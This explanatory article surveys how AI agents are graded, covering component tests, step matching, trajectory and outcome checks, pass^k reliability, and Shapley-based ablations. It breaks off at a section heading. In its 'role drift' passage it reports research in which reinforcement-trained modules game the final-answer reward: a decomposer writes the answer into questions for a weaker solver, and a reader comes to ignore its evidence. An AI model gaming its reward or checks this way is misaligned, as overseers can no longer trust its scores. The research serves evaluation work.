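# Grading AI agents at five layers: components, steps, trajectories, outcomes and business impact

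## What an agent run contains and what can be graded

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given) plus software that lets it call tools and act over many steps. Companies use agents to answer customers, repair software, change bookings and process insurance claims. Evaluating an agent means testing it and scoring what it does, which is harder than evaluating a model that answers one question. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to judging the whole car under various driving conditions.

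An evaluator can grade an agent at five layers: its separate parts, its individual decisions, the full record of a run, the state of things when the run ends, and the value of the work to the people who use it. The same agent can score well at one layer and poorly at another, so it matters which layer a score measures.

### The parts of a run

On its own, a language model has no memory from one call to the next and no means of acting. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop around the model, in which the agent reads the current state, decides on an action, carries it out, observes the result and decides again. The software that runs this loop, called the *harness*, builds the text that the model receives, executes the model's tool calls and returns the results. A *tool call* is a short structured request that the model writes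 but does not execute, such as the name of an order-lookup function with an order number as its argument. The *environment* is everything that the tools can read or change, such as databases, files and web pages.

The remaining terms follow *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide Anthropic published in January 2026. A *task* is one test, which fixes what the agent receives and what counts as success. A model's output varies, so evaluators usually have the agent try the same task several times, and each try is called a *trial*, or run. The *trajectory*, which Anthropic also calls a transcript, is the complete record of a trial, with its messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and final reply. The *outcome* is the state of the environment at the end of the trial. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the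 database contains a reservation. A *grader* is anything that scores some part of the trajectory or outcome.

Since the model never acts without a harness, an agent's score measures the two together. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5's results on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, where it scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. But according to *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), harnesses change the pass rate in particular pairings, and whether it rises or falls depends on the model.

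### One refund, five layers

Take an invented online shop with an invented refund agent. The agent should verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, issue the refund and reply. One of its runs goes like this:

1. A customer writes that the kettle in order 4471 arrived cracked and that she wants her money back.
2. The agent calls the identity tool with her e-mail address and postcode, and the tool confirms the match.
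3. The agent calls the order tool with the number 4417. No such order exists, and the tool returns an error.
4. The agent calls it again with 4471 and receives the entry: one kettle, $38, delivered nine days ago.
5. The agent searches the refund policy and receives a passage: full refund for damaged goods within 30 days of delivery, with five to ten working days for the money to reach the card.
6. The agent compares nine days with 30 and concludes that the customer qualifies.
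7. The agent calls the refund tool for $38 to the original card, and the tool writes the refund into the shop's database.
8. The agent replies that the money will arrive within two days.

| Layer | What a grader looks at | What it would find |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The policy search alone, on a prepared set of questions | The search returns the right passage for damaged goods |
| Step | The order lookup at entry 3, given everything before it | Wrong: the agent swapped two digits |
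| Trajectory | All eight entries, in order | Identity check before refund; one wasted call; a promise that contradicts the policy |
| Outcome | The shop's database after the last entry | Correct: one refund of $38 on order 4471, nothing else changed |
| Business impact | What the work did for the shop and the customer | She writes again on day three to ask where her money is, and an employee spends six minutes answering |

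The swapped digits are a *silent fault*, an error in a run that leaves the final state correct. The promise of two days is more serious because it misinforms the customer. If the shop counts this run as a success based on its database, it has recorded a *corrupt success*, a run scored as successful although the agent broke a required rule or misinformed the user.

A developer can test a component without running the agent, for example by putting two hundred policy questions to the search function. Business impact is hard to see in a single run. The shop would measure it over thousands of cases as a change in staff time, money or service, or estimate it by asking whether a support manager would accept the work or what someone would pay for it. Steps and trajectories overlap more than they appear to in the table. A step grader applied to entry 8 would also have caught the false promise, but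 someone would have had to choose that entry for grading.

### The layer and the grader

Mohammadi and colleagues' survey treats the objectives of evaluation (what is graded) and the process (how it is graded) as separate dimensions. People often confuse the two. For example, "We use an LLM judge" (a language model as grader) describes only the process, and doesn't specify whether the judge reads one tool call, a whole trajectory or only the closing message.

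Anthropic sorts graders into three kinds. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it tends to reject valid answers that differ from the expected pattern. An LLM judge can handle free text, but its verdicts vary between calls and need calibration against human ones. Human experts set the standard for quality but are slow and expensive. Graders and layers can be combined freely, as in the evaluation Anthropic's guide sketches for a refund agent. To grade the outcome, code checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. To grade the trajectory, code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100, sent a confirmation and took at most ten turns. An LLM judge decides whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. An agent that paid the right sum without checking identity would pass the code check for the refund and fail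 the one for identity, so a single "code-based score" would mean very little.

### Diagnosability and closeness to value

The layers can be compared on two qualities. *Diagnosability* is how well a bad score shows the developer what went wrong and where. *Closeness to value* is how well a good score predicts the benefit the agent's users want.

A failed component test is easy to act on. If the policy search misses the passage on damaged goods, the developer repairs the policy search. But a passed test is little assurance that the customer got the right answer. In the kettle case, the search worked and the customer still got false information. Repeat messages from customers matter directly to the shop, but a rise in their number is harder to act on because it could come from the search, the model, a confusing policy or a slow bank.

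*AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing strategy from the consultancy Thoughtworks, argues more generally that evaluation costs more and pinpoints the cause of a failure less precisely as it moves from parts towards results. A team should therefore, it argues, catch each failure at the lowest layer it can.

Experience with two benchmarks fits this principle. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks, such as refunds, in which code checks the final state of the databases. The checks return only pass or fail, so explaining the failures required classifying each failed run from the messages, tool calls and errors in its trajectory. On average across 14 models, 79.9% of the failures fell under tool use, meaning that the agent did not recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup, and sometimes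 carried on as if the action had worked. *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace, has the same problem one layer higher, where a final business result combines many decisions into one number. It therefore adds measures of single skills, such as the return on advertising spend, and lets an evaluator restore an earlier state of the business and try a different decision from the same point.

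The ordering generally holds but has exceptions. An outcome check that finds the refund on the wrong card almost identifies the faulty argument. A correct final state also doesn't guarantee value. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) note in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service, that an agent can leave the database in the correct state and still have issued a return without the customer's confirmation.

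### Cost, delay and noise

Practical constraints such as cost and delay limit which scores a team can collect, and both depend partly on the grader and partly on the layer. A team can run automated tests on every change to the agent. In an A/B test, a company gives some real customers a changed version and compares the groups. Anthropic estimates that this takes days or weeks, and it covers only changes the company has already released to customers.

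Noise is the variation in a score when nothing about the agent has changed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times per configuration on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and collected 60,000 trajectories. The score of the same configuration varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Some randomness remained even when the model's sampling temperature was set to zero, which in theory removes it. A reported gain of two or three points from a single run may therefore be luck. Wiedmann and colleagues tested agents on scientific tasks with a time limit and found that in 42% of configurations, some runs finished and others did not. They recommend about five runs per configuration for a reliable comparison.

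More runs cure only part of the problem. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the noise between runs from the differences between tasks. With M tasks and N trials of each, the variance of the average score is

(τ² + q/N) / M

where τ² is the variance of the true success rates across tasks and q is the average run-to-run variance of a single trial. Extra trials shrink only q/N. Extra tasks shrink everything. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 trials of each, the average was 0.4825 with a standard error of 0.073. Someone who treated the 400 trials as 400 independent tasks would have reported 0.025, about a third of the true uncertainty about tasks outside the set.

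### pass@k and pass^k

Repeated trials also allow a different question from the average: how consistent is the agent? Two measures answer it from opposite ends. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k trials of the same task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If each trial succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k  and  pass^k = p^k.

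Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Its chance of succeeding three times in a row is about 42% (0.75³), and its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is about 98% (1 − 0.25³). A programmer who can test several proposed repairs and keep the one that works may care about the 98%. The refund shop can send each customer only one reply, so the 42% is the relevant figure.

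Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k trials of the same task. In their retail tasks, GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded in about 61% of single trials, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

In practice p is unknown, so pass^k has to be estimated. From n trials of a task with c successes, the standard estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the share of all possible groups of k trials in which every trial succeeded. With 8 successes in 10 trials and k = 3, the estimate is 56/120, or 0.47. Cubing the observed success rate of 0.8 gives 0.51, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

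They also insist on estimating pass^k for each task before averaging over tasks. Suppose the refund agent always succeeds on cracked kettles and succeeds half the time on late parcels. Its average success rate is 75%, but its pass^3 over the two tasks is (1 + 0.125)/2, or 56%, rather than the 42% you would get by cubing the average. The gap can be much larger on real data. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of single trials on Thinkingbox, and Li and colleagues give its pass^20 as 47.53%. If it had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would have succeeded twenty times in a row only about 0.03% of the time. The model must have been close to perfect on nearly half the tasks and much weaker on the rest. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, had a pass@20 of 89.35% and a pass^20 of 10.93%, so it could solve most tasks sometimes but few of them every time. These are different problems for a developer,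 but the single-trial averages (66.50% for Opus and 51.70% for Qwen) barely show the difference.

### How published schemes divide the layers

There is no standard way to divide up what can be graded in an agent run. Anthropic's graders evaluate either the transcript or the outcome. Badagi and colleagues use a pyramid of five layers, numbered 0 to 4, but they draw the boundaries in different places from the five layers above.

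| Layer | Anthropic | Badagi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Component | No separate object | Layer 0 (tools, prompt templates and data formats, without calls to a model) and Layer 1 (single prompts, retrieval, tool selection) |
| Step | Part of the transcript | Tool-call accuracy, within Layer 2 |
| Trajectory | Transcript | Layer 2 for one agent, Layer 3 for several working together |
| Outcome | Outcome | Goal completion, within Layer 4 |
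| Business impact | Outside automated tests: production monitoring, A/B tests, user feedback | Part of the stated aim of Layer 4 |

Badagi and colleagues call the pyramid's top layer "Business Outcome Evaluations", but the indicators they list for it are goal completion, factual accuracy, compliance with business rules, hallucination (fabricated content) and performance on regression tests. These cover what the agent produced or achieved, but none measures a change in the company's time or money. The refund agent could therefore score well on Layer 4 while the shop's support costs stayed the same.

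Other schemes group the layers differently. Amazon Web Services' *Evaluating AI agents* puts the underlying language model in the bottom layer, components in the middle, and the final response, task completion, cost and customer experience together at the top. *AgentAtlas* (2026) separates outcome correctness, trajectory quality and the quality of "control decisions", the points at which an agent must act, ask, refuse, stop, confirm or recover. Those decisions belong to the step layer.

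## Grading components in isolation

A component test runs one part of an agent on its own with fixed inputs and compares its outputs with known right answers. Because the other parts can't spoil the inputs or repair a bad output, a failure comes from the part under test, unless the answer key is wrong. The value of a pass is less certain, as the kettle case showed.

### Retrieval and function calling

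To test the refund agent's policy search, someone first marks which passages of the policy are relevant to each test question. *Precision* is the share of returned passages that are relevant. *Recall* is the share of relevant passages that the search returned. Suppose a customer asks about a damaged kettle from a clearance sale, and the only relevant passages are one on damage and one on sale items. If the search returns five passages, including the one on damage but not the one on sale items, precision is 1/5 and recall is 1/2. Returning more passages tends to raise recall and lower precision. For refunds, low recall is usually worse, since the model can't apply a rule it never received. Precision and recall don't measure how well the model uses the passages.

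A function-calling test gives the model a request and a description of the available functions, then checks the call the model writes. For the cracked kettle, the right answer is an order lookup with the number 4471. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) present the best-known benchmark of this skill in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. The benchmark's basic tests check the written call without running the function. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) uses three of the benchmark's categories: a single call, several calls to one function (such as the weather in several cities), and several calls to different functions. In that paper, an answer scores 1 if the function name, the arguments and the structure of the calls all match the expected answer, and 0 otherwise. A lookup of order 4417 would score 0, and the developer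 could see at once which argument was wrong.

Small models already do well on single calls, but even a test of one isolated skill measures the model together with the prompt format. In *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (2026), Gemma-3 12B, an open model from Google, scored 77.3% on the simple category with ordinary prompting and 93.2% with the paper's own way of asking for the call. The paper's method also raised the smaller Gemma-3 4B's score on that category from 64.3% to 87.6%, but lowered it from 91.5% to 85.0% where the model had to choose among several functions.

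Conversations are much harder. *PROOF-Gen* (2026) tested two other small models on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, where Gemma 4 E4B scored 12.5% and Qwen3-4B scored 23.6%. On tasks where the model has to detect that a function it needs is missing, they scored 0% and 11.7%, respectively.

The current version of the leaderboard, V4, dates from July 2025 and gives these longer tasks most of the weight. Agentic tasks such as web search count for 40% of the overall score and multi-turn conversations for 30%. Two groups of mostly single-call tests and a test of recognising when no function applies count for 10% each. A third-party tracker, LLM Reference's *BFCL* page, listed 56 model variants in late October 2026, with overall scores from 7.2 to 77.5. A component score has to come from the single-call categories rather than the overall score. Failures on the longer tests are also harder to diagnose,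 because a conversation can fail without a single wrong call. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026), which re-scores the multi-turn categories, notes that a conversation counts as a failure if it hits the step limit or outgrows the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in). That happened in 1 to 62 of the 200 long-context conversations, depending on the open model.

### The monotonicity assumption

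A developer who improves the policy search expects the agent to handle more refunds correctly. This expectation assumes *monotonicity*, which means that improving one part improves the whole, or at least doesn't make it worse.

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, give a formal version. They consider a system with a fixed sequence of L modules, each of which calls a language model, and ask which model to put in which module. Let f be an allocation of models to modules and z a task. They assume that

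p(f, z) = h(p₁(f, z), p₂(f, z), …, p_L(f, z)),

where p is the performance of the whole system on the task (1 for success, 0 for failure), pᵢ is the performance of module i, and h is an increasing function.

An increasing h doesn't settle the matter. Each pᵢ depends on the entire allocation f, so a change to one module can alter the performance of another. A new policy search might find the right passage more often but return such long extracts that the model writing the reply overlooks the deadline. Chen and colleagues therefore add two conditions:

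- **Intra-monotone:** if model A does at least as well as model B in module i under one arrangement of the other modules, it does so under every arrangement.
- **Inter-monotone:** if replacing A with B improves module i, the replacement never lowers the performance of any other module.

When both conditions hold, a developer can build the best system by choosing the best model for each module separately. Chen and colleagues say the conditions do not always hold in practice, but their selection method still worked well when they tried it.

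One of their experiments shows where the assumption works best. Each of 100 questions contained a table of 200 small arithmetic tasks and asked for the answer to one of them. A "locate" module had to extract the right task and a "solve" module had to answer it. The tasks had the form "What is 48 + (10.9 > 10.11)?", where a true comparison counts as 1, so the answer is 49. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always located the right task, but in the printed example it got the comparison wrong. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved tasks without mistakes but extracted the wrong ones. Each model did badly when used for both modules, but using Claude to locate and Gemini to solve gave the right answer every time.

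The end-to-end score was a poor guide to that combination. A greedy search, which keeps a change only if the final score rises, got stuck at a low accuracy, probably because a better solver makes little difference while the locator is still passing it the wrong task. Separate scores for each module, here from an LLM judge, still showed the improvement. This advantage of grading components depends on the two modules not interfering with each other.

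### A test of the assumption on older dialogue systems

The most direct test of the assumption predates today's agents. In *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied systems that help people find things such as restaurants and trains. A typical system had four parts that ran in sequence. The first interpreted the user's sentence, a state tracker recorded what the user wanted, a policy chose the next action, and a text generator put that action into words. Some systems merged two or more of these parts.

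The researchers assembled 16 configurations and tested each one in conversations with a simulated user. Every configuration faced the same 1,000 goals, such as finding a Japanese restaurant in the centre of town and getting its phone number. A dialogue succeeded if, within 20 turns, the system offered something that met all the constraints and gave all the requested information. The researchers also scored the parts separately on single turns. In each comparison below, only the named part changes.

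| Part | Option | Score in isolation | Dialogues that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | BERT | F1 86.21 | 80.9% |
| | MILU | F1 83.27 | 77.6% |
| State tracker | SUMBT | Joint accuracy 46.65% | 27.8% |
| | TRADE | Joint accuracy 48.62% | 22.4% |
| | COMER | Joint accuracy 48.79% | 17.3% |
| Text generator | Retrieval | BLEU 33.1 | 80.9% |
| | SCLSTM | BLEU 51.6 | 43.0% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number. Joint accuracy is the share of turns where every recorded value is correct. BLEU measures how closely a text's wording matches a reference text.

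In language understanding, BERT beat MILU in isolation and also produced the better system. Among the state trackers, TRADE was about two points more accurate than SUMBT, but its system succeeded 5.4 points less often, a gap too large to attribute to chance with 1,000 goals. The reversal was largest for the text generators. SCLSTM had by far the better BLEU score, but putting it into the best system cut the success rate almost in half.

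One of several causes of these reversals is that the measure can reward the wrong thing. BLEU rewards familiar wording, so a reply can score well without including the phone number the user asked for. Takanobu and colleagues suggest that missing or superfluous details matter more than BLEU in this kind of dialogue, and their figures support this. Among three models that merged the policy with the text generator, HDSA had nearly twice the BLEU score of LaRL (23.6 against 12.8) but completed fewer dialogues (34.3% against 47.7%). A different component measure, the rate of task success on single turns, ranked all three models in the same order as dialogue completion. The reversals are therefore partly due to the choice of metric, which a developer can change.

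The isolated tests were also unrealistic because they gave each component the correct output of the one before it. In a conversation, components had to work with the actual output, and mistakes carried over into later turns. In one sample dialogue, a system with SUMBT failed to record the price range, and the simulated user then kept asking for a postcode and never got it.

The trackers in the table passed on the user's constraints (a restaurant, in the centre) but not the user's intention, such as confirming the time of a booking, so the policy couldn't act on it. This helps explain why all three systems with these trackers did much worse than the best system, which recorded intentions separately and scored 80.9%. Takanobu and colleagues offer only a tentative explanation for why TRADE did worse than SUMBT, which is that the answer key contained errors.

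The simulated user is another reason for caution. It was a program built from the same collection of dialogues that supplied the retrieval generator's sentences, so it may have understood those sentences unusually well, and the 38-point gap might be smaller with people. The researchers also tested five systems on human users, but the one with SCLSTM was not among them.

### Modules that stop doing their job

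In the 2020 study, good parts made a poor system, but a system's final score can also improve while one of its parts stops doing its job. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, call this *role drift*. They trained two systems of small language models with reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer.

In one system, a "reader" answered yes-or-no questions from a passage that a search had found. To test whether it used the passage, the researchers replaced the passage with one that implied the opposite answer. For example, if the question asked whether two mountains are in the same state, the altered passage might put one of them in Nevada. After training, the reader was more accurate on ordinary questions, but it followed the altered evidence 54% of the time, down from 86%. That is close to the 50.6% expected of a reader that ignores the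 passage completely.

The other system had a "decomposer" that was supposed to split a hard question into simpler ones for a much weaker "solver". During training, the decomposer began writing the answer into the simpler questions for the solver to copy. The share of these questions that contained the answer rose from 14% to 60%, and the system's accuracy rose by 31 percentage points. When Cao and colleagues added a penalty that kept the decomposer to its original role, accuracy rose by only 5.7 points, and on average 86% of the improvement disappeared. The exact share depends on the strength of the penalty, and the researchers chose a weak solver, which made leaking answers more rewarding. Many company agents use ready-made models without this kind of joint training, so the result doesn't show that role drift is common in practice.

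A developer can't tell from a rising final score whether the parts still work as designed. If the refund agent's model had learned to rely on its memory of a 30-day limit instead of the policy passage it is given, it would answer correctly until the shop changed the limit to 14 days. A component test can catch this before the change if it includes altered policies. An ordinary test with the current policy would not, because the model's memory and the passage give the same answer.

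### Removing and adding one part at a time

An *ablation* grades a part without isolating it. The developer removes the part, runs the whole agent again and attributes the change in the final score to that part. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (Nguyen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions. *Leave-one-in* adds a single part to the bare agent to test whether it is sufficient for a gain, and *leave-one-out* removes a single part from the full agent to test whether it is necessary.

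The two versions can give very different answers. Suppose the refund agent has two optional parts, the policy search and a calculator that counts the days since delivery. On 100 invented test cases it performs as follows:

| Parts switched on | Correct refunds |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50 |
| Search only | 54 |
| Calculator only | 52 |
| Both | 70 |

Most cases need both the 30-day limit from the search and the number of days from the calculator. Together, the two parts added 20 refunds. Leave-one-in credits the search with 4 and the calculator with 2, a total of 6. Leave-one-out credits the search with 18 (70 − 52) and the calculator with 16 (70 − 54), a total of 34.

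The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, resolves this by averaging over every order in which the parts could be added. The search adds 4 if it comes first and 18 if it comes second, so its credit is 11. The calculator adds 2 or 16, so its credit is 9. Now the total is 20, as it should be. For a set N of parts, the credit of part i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

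where the sum runs over every set S of parts that excludes i, v(S) is the agent's score with only the parts in S, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, applied the formula to four modules of an agent: planning, reasoning, action and reflection. They ran each module on either a small baseline model or a stronger one, and tested all 16 combinations. They swapped models instead of removing modules because an agent can hardly run without a module that acts. The number of combinations doubles with each additional module, so ten modules would require 1,024 full evaluations.

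### Gains that do not add up

Recent experiments on agent harnesses show that interactions like the one between search and calculator are common. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Research*, improved five modules of a harness separately and tested each one with the model Qwen3.5-27B on 57 tasks in simulated apps. The original harness completed 67.8% of the tasks. The separate gains ranged from 4.7 to 13.5 points and add up to 40.6, which would have brought the agent to an impossible 108%. All five together gained 17.0 points. The best parts didn't make the best combination, either. A skills module that scored 75.4% by itself led to a combined score of 80.7%, and replacing it with one that scored 73.7% raised the combination to 84.8%. (The weaker module's score varied by about seven points between runs, so the two may really have been equally good alone.)

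Parts can also depend on each other. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes a harness for a small model that contained a ledger and a file of lessons. Adding the ledger alone made no difference beyond noise, while adding both raised the development score by 0.076. Removing the lessons from the full harness lowered the score by 0.049, and removing the ledger, along with some controls that depended on it, lowered it by 0.088. As in the invented example, the two losses add up to more than the joint gain.

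However, gains from separate components can fail to add up for reasons other than interaction between them. Nguyen and colleagues optimised four sections of an agent's instructions and tested them on 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation. The gains from optimising each section alone added up to 0.164, but optimising all four together gained only 0.015. The budget was split four ways, which left too little for the optimiser to accept any changes, so every section stayed empty. Optimising the self-correction section with its own budget had gained 0.119, but leaving that section out of the "full" version made almost no difference because it was empty.

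*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) provides the most complete set of measurements, covering all 32 combinations of five parts: tool use, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On questions that require combining facts from several documents, the small model Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.233 with tool use alone, averaged over ten repetitions. The score measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Adding reasoning lowered it to 0.215 and adding reflection lowered it to 0.193, but adding both gave 0.220. Each part looks harmful when added by itself, but reasoning raises the score when reflection is already present.

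Liu also found that a simple model, in which each component adds or subtracts a fixed amount, explains 91.6% of the variation between the 32 scores and predicts new combinations better than a model with interactions between pairs. This gives only limited support for grading components separately, because whether the agent has tools at all explains about 86% of the variation, by a calculation from the 32 scores. Agents without the tool component also lacked the standard way of submitting an answer. The large effect of removing tools doesn't help a developer decide whether to add another component, such as reflection.

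How much a part helps also depends on the model and the task. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B, adding reflection to tool use raised the score from 0.369 to 0.441, although this was a single run. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, it hardly mattered which parts Liu added to tool use. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), a module that made the agent explore several approaches raised the score by 2.8 points on a computer-use test but lowered it by 1.6 on a software-repair test.

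Noise further limits the method. In *AEL*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) built an agent that manages a simulated share portfolio and learns from its results. They compared giving every part equal credit for a result with a more elaborate scheme partly based on Shapley values. The agent's ratio of return to risk was 2.13 with equal credit and 1.04 with the elaborate scheme. The agent had few results to learn from, and they were erratic, so the credit the elaborate scheme assigned mostly reflected noise.

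### What a component test can locate

A component test is most useful when a developer is about to change a component or already suspects that one is faulty. In the kettle case, the developer could test the model on messages containing order numbers to measure how often it swaps digits. They could also give it customer questions paired with policy passages to measure how often it promises a refund sooner than the policy allows.

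Running the same test on two sets of inputs can also reveal errors caused by earlier components. If the model writes correct replies from hand-picked passages but poor ones from the passages that the search returned in real runs, the search is the better component to fix first. Takanobu and colleagues recommend judging any new module inside a complete system, with simulated or human users. Their results support doing this before claiming that an improved component improves the agent.

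Some faults appear only when components are considered together. Suppose the refund agent pays the customer before verifying their identity. Each call uses the right function and arguments, so each would pass a function-calling test. But the calls are in the wrong order, which a test of isolated calls does not check.

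## Grading individual steps

A step test grades an action together with the situation in which the agent chose it, so it can catch a refund paid before the identity check.

Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, define a step formally. At time t, the agent receives an observation oₜ, such as a screenshot, which shows only part of the state of the environment. Given the user's instruction i, it picks an action aₜ from its *policy* π, which assigns a probability to every possible action:

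aₜ ~ π(· | oₜ, i)

Agents usually need to remember earlier observations as well.

Unlike the inputs to a component test, which the tester chooses, the input to a step comes largely from the agent's earlier decisions. In the kettle case, the agent got a "no such order" error at entry 4 only because it had swapped two digits at entry 3. A tester writing order-lookup questions in advance might never include that error, yet the customer's refund depended on how the agent responded to it.

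### Matching and labelling

In *action matching*, the evaluator records a person completing a task and treats each recorded action as the right answer for that step. The agent sees the instruction, the person's earlier actions and the current screen, and proposes the next action. The test is *offline* because the evaluator doesn't carry out the proposal, and the next step follows the recording regardless of what the agent proposed. In an *online* test, the agent acts in a working environment and must continue from the results of its own actions. Offline tests are cheaper and easier to repeat, and they give a score for every step instead of one pass or fail per task.

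The rules for a match depend on the action. *OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source project on agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. In its offline test, a click counts if it lands inside a box around the target, and a keyboard shortcut must match exactly. The grader compares typed text by edit distance, the number of character changes that turn one text into the other. The agent must also declare the task finished at exactly the right step.

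A recording can contain mistakes. In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found wrong action types or wrong screen positions in about 20% of AndroidControl, a well-known set of recorded phone tasks. They used a language model to check a sample of 500 steps and kept 398. On the uncorrected data, a perfect agent would be marked wrong on roughly one step in five.

In *step labelling*, a person or a language model reads one of the agent's own runs and marks each step as helpful, neutral or harmful. The labeller can accept any sensible action and sees the situations the agent got into. But every new run needs new labels, whereas one recording can test every later version of the agent.

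Step labels come from research on mathematics, where *outcome supervision* trains a model on whether its final answer is right and *process supervision* trains it on whether each line of working is right. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) found that both led to similar rates of wrong answers on school-level problems, but that feedback on the steps was important for getting the reasoning right too. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found process supervision clearly better on harder problems. A wrong step is more serious for an agent because, as *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out, a model can often correct a line of mathematics, but an agent can't always unsend an email or restore a deleted file.

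### How errors compound

Suppose the refund agent makes the right decision at 95% of its steps. If errors are independent and every error is final, it completes a 20-step task with probability 0.95^20, or 36%. Now suppose it notices and repairs four errors in five. Only 1% of steps then lead to a lasting error, and the probability of success rises to 0.99^20, or 82%. For an agent with per-step accuracy p that repairs a share r of its errors over n steps, the formula is

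success = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]^n.

| Steps in the task | 95% accuracy, no repairs | 95% accuracy, four errors in five repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |

An action-matching test would give both agents 95%, because neither ever faces the consequences of its own mistakes. But the formula makes repairs look easier than they are, because repairs use up steps and some errors, such as a refund to a stranger's card, may be impossible to reverse.

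Errors aren't independent either. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to reopen the last closed browser tab. In some runs it used a keyboard shortcut, which took one step, and in others it went through the history menu, which took many. Both are valid first actions, but the longer route leaves more room for mistakes. They also found that a single omission, such as not clicking "Save", could make an otherwise correct run fail.

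Published results show how much agents with similar step scores can differ. Yang and colleagues tested agents offline on the 398 corrected steps from AndroidControl. They also tested agents online on AndroidWorld, with up to 20 steps for each of 115 tasks on simulated phones. UGround, in the table, is a separate model that finds where to click.

| Agent | Correct steps, offline | Completed tasks, online |
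|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini with UGround | 52.8% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 56.5% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4o with UGround | 57.0% | 42.6% |
| GUI-Libra-3B | 57.3% | 25.2% |
| GUI-Libra-7B | 59.3% | 29.6% |
| GUI-Libra-8B | 64.3% | 42.6% |

GPT-4o and GUI-Libra-3B had almost equal scores on single steps, but GPT-4o's task completion rate was 17 percentage points higher. GPT-5-mini had the lowest step score in the table and still completed more tasks than GUI-Libra-7B. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues trained the GUI-Libra models on recordings that included AndroidControl, which would make them more likely to choose the recorded action when several actions would work. The larger models' better recovery from mistakes may also have contributed.

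### GUI-Libra's theorem

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when offline step matching predicts online success. In the theorem, a state s includes the instruction and the history so far. A *valid* action is one that correctly advances the task, and the recording contains exactly one valid action for each state. The other quantities are:

- H, the maximum number of steps in a run.
- J(π), the probability that the agent completes the task online within H steps.
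- M(π), the offline score. This is the probability that the agent chooses the recorded action, averaged over the states in the recordings.
- η(π), the probability that the agent chooses a valid action other than the recorded one, averaged over the same states.
- C(π), the largest value of dₜ(s)/μ(s) over all steps t and recorded states s. Here dₜ(s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t of its own run, and μ(s) is the probability of that state in the recordings.

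The theorem makes two assumptions. Every failed run contains at least one invalid action, and the agent never reaches a state that has zero probability in the recordings. Then

J(π) ≥ 1 − H · C(π) · (1 − M(π) − η(π)).

To prove this, note that the agent chooses an invalid action with probability 1 − M − η, averaged over the recorded states. At any step of the agent's own runs, this probability is at most C times as high. Adding up these limits over the H steps gives an upper limit on the chance of at least one invalid action. By the first assumption, a run without an invalid action succeeds, so the chance of failure has the same upper limit.

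An offline test measures only M. If C is bounded and η is small or similar across agents, a higher offline score raises the guaranteed minimum. But if either quantity differs between agents, the agent with the higher score may be worse.

The formula gives only a minimum success rate, which is often too low to be useful. C can't be less than 1, because the agent's states can't all be rarer than in the recordings. With 20 steps, C = 1 and valid choices 95% of the time, the guaranteed success rate is 1 − 20 × 0.05, which is zero. Such an agent might succeed 36% or 82% of the time, depending on how well it recovers. The first assumption also excludes an agent that takes only sensible steps but runs out of steps before it finishes.

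### Unfamiliar states and uncredited actions

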